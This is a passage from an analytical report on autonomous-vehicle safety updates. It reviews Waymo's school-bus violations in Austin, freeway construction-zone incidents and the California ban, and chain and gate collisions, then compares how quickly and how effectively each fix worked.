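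Austin ISD demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo disagreed with the district's view of the risk and declined, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

An unfinished rollout cannot have caused the later violations. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* gives dates for three in December and one on 12 January 2026. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. Federal investigators later added an incident from 25 March.

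Austin's figures do not show whether the hotfix helped. The district's count of violations rose by five in the eight weeks after its letter, but schools were closed for two or three of those weeks. At the earlier average of 1.5 a week, the count would have risen by about eight in the weeks when schools were open. If the underlying rate had not changed, a rise of five or fewer would still happen by chance about one time in five.

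One of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes how a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

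The software had correctly stopped the car and sent a remote assistant a sensible question, so correcting how it weighs one rule against another would not have prevented this incident. A safety case claim that the car stays stopped for school buses also depends on how often remote assistants answer correctly, which retesting the prediction model does not measure.

Five human drivers passed the same bus, so Waymo's record might look acceptable when compared with people's. Waymo's Safety Board reviewed how often people improperly pass school buses before it decided on the recall. Austin school police offered a different comparison, reporting that about 98 per cent of people cited for passing a bus in the first semester did not get a second citation. That comparison is not quite fair to Waymo, because its Austin fleet drives far more than any one person. But the cars share the same software,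 so every car can repeat a fault until engineers correct it.

Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall failed to fully address the issue. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal review of whether the remedy had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified came after Waymo had finished installing the hotfix. The problem therefore persisted, but the hotfix may still have reduced the rate of incidents. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the ten months after it (invented figures), 60 per cent would have come afterwards, even though the rate had fallen from ten a month to three.

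St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that Waymo has had no school-bus citations since March 2026. If this reflects better driving, much of the improvement may come from changes made after the hotfix. But a car gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer records the violation, so Waymo would also need to show from its own logs how often its cars encountered stopped school buses and remained stopped for them.

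### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's experience on freeways closely resembles the road-worker update used as an example throughout this report. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explains that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

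Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and prepared a broader correction. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car whenever it might be in one. The company also changed how it handled planned closures and allowed remote staff to help more if a car entered one. It began installing the software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the installation on 29 June. Its report does not describe how engineers tested the correction.

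The problem returned in autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents involving Waymo's cars between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

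California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard" because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too, but continued to serve city streets.

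It isn't clear whether the June correction covered too few situations or a later release undid part of it, and the answer matters for the safety case. If the correction was too narrow, engineers need to find the kinds of closure they left out. If a later release weakened it, they need to find out why that release passed their regression tests, which should by then have included the spring incidents.

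Waymo also responded more slowly in autumn than in spring. In May, it restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars entered a construction zone. In autumn, it continued driverless freeway service through eight incidents in about five weeks, and three more cars entered closed lanes before the state intervened. A safety performance indicator with a threshold of, say, two entries a month would have required a response in October.

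By 30 November, Waymo had issued two recalls. One concerns the closed lanes and covers all 4,488 driverless vehicles in the fleet. Waymo had no software fix for this problem at that point, so it was keeping the cars off freeways. The other recall concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had updated the software before filing that recall, but the fix was too new to know how well it worked on the road.

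Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so engineers can collect the data they need while someone is ready to brake. Before the department lifts the ban, it wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has not said how long its review will take.

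### Collisions with chains and gates

An update that was both fast and clearly successful is hard to find in the public record. The best-documented success was slow. From December 2022, Waymo's cars occasionally hit chains, gates and similar barriers across the road because the software did not detect them properly or responded badly. Engineers were already working on the problem when NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024. They improved the software over several releases, and the last, dated 7 November 2024, reached the whole fleet by 26 December.

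Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) states that this version "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions, but gives no figures. The collision dates offer some support. Waymo told NHTSA about nine collisions between 28 February and 11 December 2024, nearly one a month, in addition to seven that the agency had already cited. It lists none in the four and a half months between the end of the rollout and the report of 12 May 2025. At the earlier rate, a gap that long would occur by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. This is good evidence of a reduction, provided Waymo kept the list up to date until it filed the report.

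### Comparing the cases

The time to a fix in the table runs from the first known event until the whole fleet had the new software. For Cruise, it ends at the recall.

| Case | Time to a fix | Restriction in the meantime | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise: response after a collision (2023) | About 5 weeks | State suspended driverless permits | Driverless service never resumed |
| Waymo: chains and gates (2022–2024) | About 2 years | None reported | No later collisions listed by May 2025 |
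| Waymo: school buses (2025) | 8 weeks | None; company declined the district's request | Violations continued until at least March 2026 |
| Waymo: flooded roads (April 2026) | Fix still in development at filing in May | Same day | No results published |
| Waymo: construction zones (spring 2026) | 11 weeks | Freeway driving restricted | Cars entered closed lanes again in autumn |
| Waymo: closed freeway lanes (autumn 2026) | No fix by 30 November | No driverless freeway trips | Restriction still in force |

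The school-bus hotfix reached the fleet far sooner than the correction for gates, but it left more of the problem unsolved. Gates are easier to test because they stay in place, while an encounter with a school bus also involves its passengers and other traffic. A faster correction for gates would have prevented several collisions, so the comparison does not show that slow fixes are better. But a company gains little from a quick update if it validates the update only against the cause it has just found and leaves other causes of the same dangerous behaviour in place.

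Restricting the ODD is the quickest protection in these cases. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected water on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. Waymo changed its maps and weather controls that day to keep cars away from faster roads at risk of flooding (Waymo, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

A restriction works only if the company can tell where or when the danger will arise. Weather forecasts help with floods, and road authorities announce many construction projects in advance. Unannounced lane closures are harder to avoid, which is a good reason to exclude freeways altogether, although the same trips then use city streets, with more junctions and pedestrians. Waymo would also have lost many trips if it had stopped driving in Austin for the few hours a day of the school run, but during those hours it would have removed a danger to children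 that its software did not yet handle.

These cases do not show how often updates go wrong, because the public hears only about the few that lead to an incident or a recall. Faults that engineers catch before release rarely become public, so recalls may make testing look weaker and monitoring more important than they are. Waymo appears often in the table partly because it runs a large driverless fleet, so its number of recalls does not measure how it compares with other developers.

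Companies also rarely publish their safety cases, so outsiders cannot tell whether the one for Waymo's August 2025 release claimed that the car stays stopped for school buses. If it did, the events of that September contradicted the claim, and Waymo should have marked it as false until a fix was shown to work. If it did not, the safety case had a gap that correcting the software would not close.
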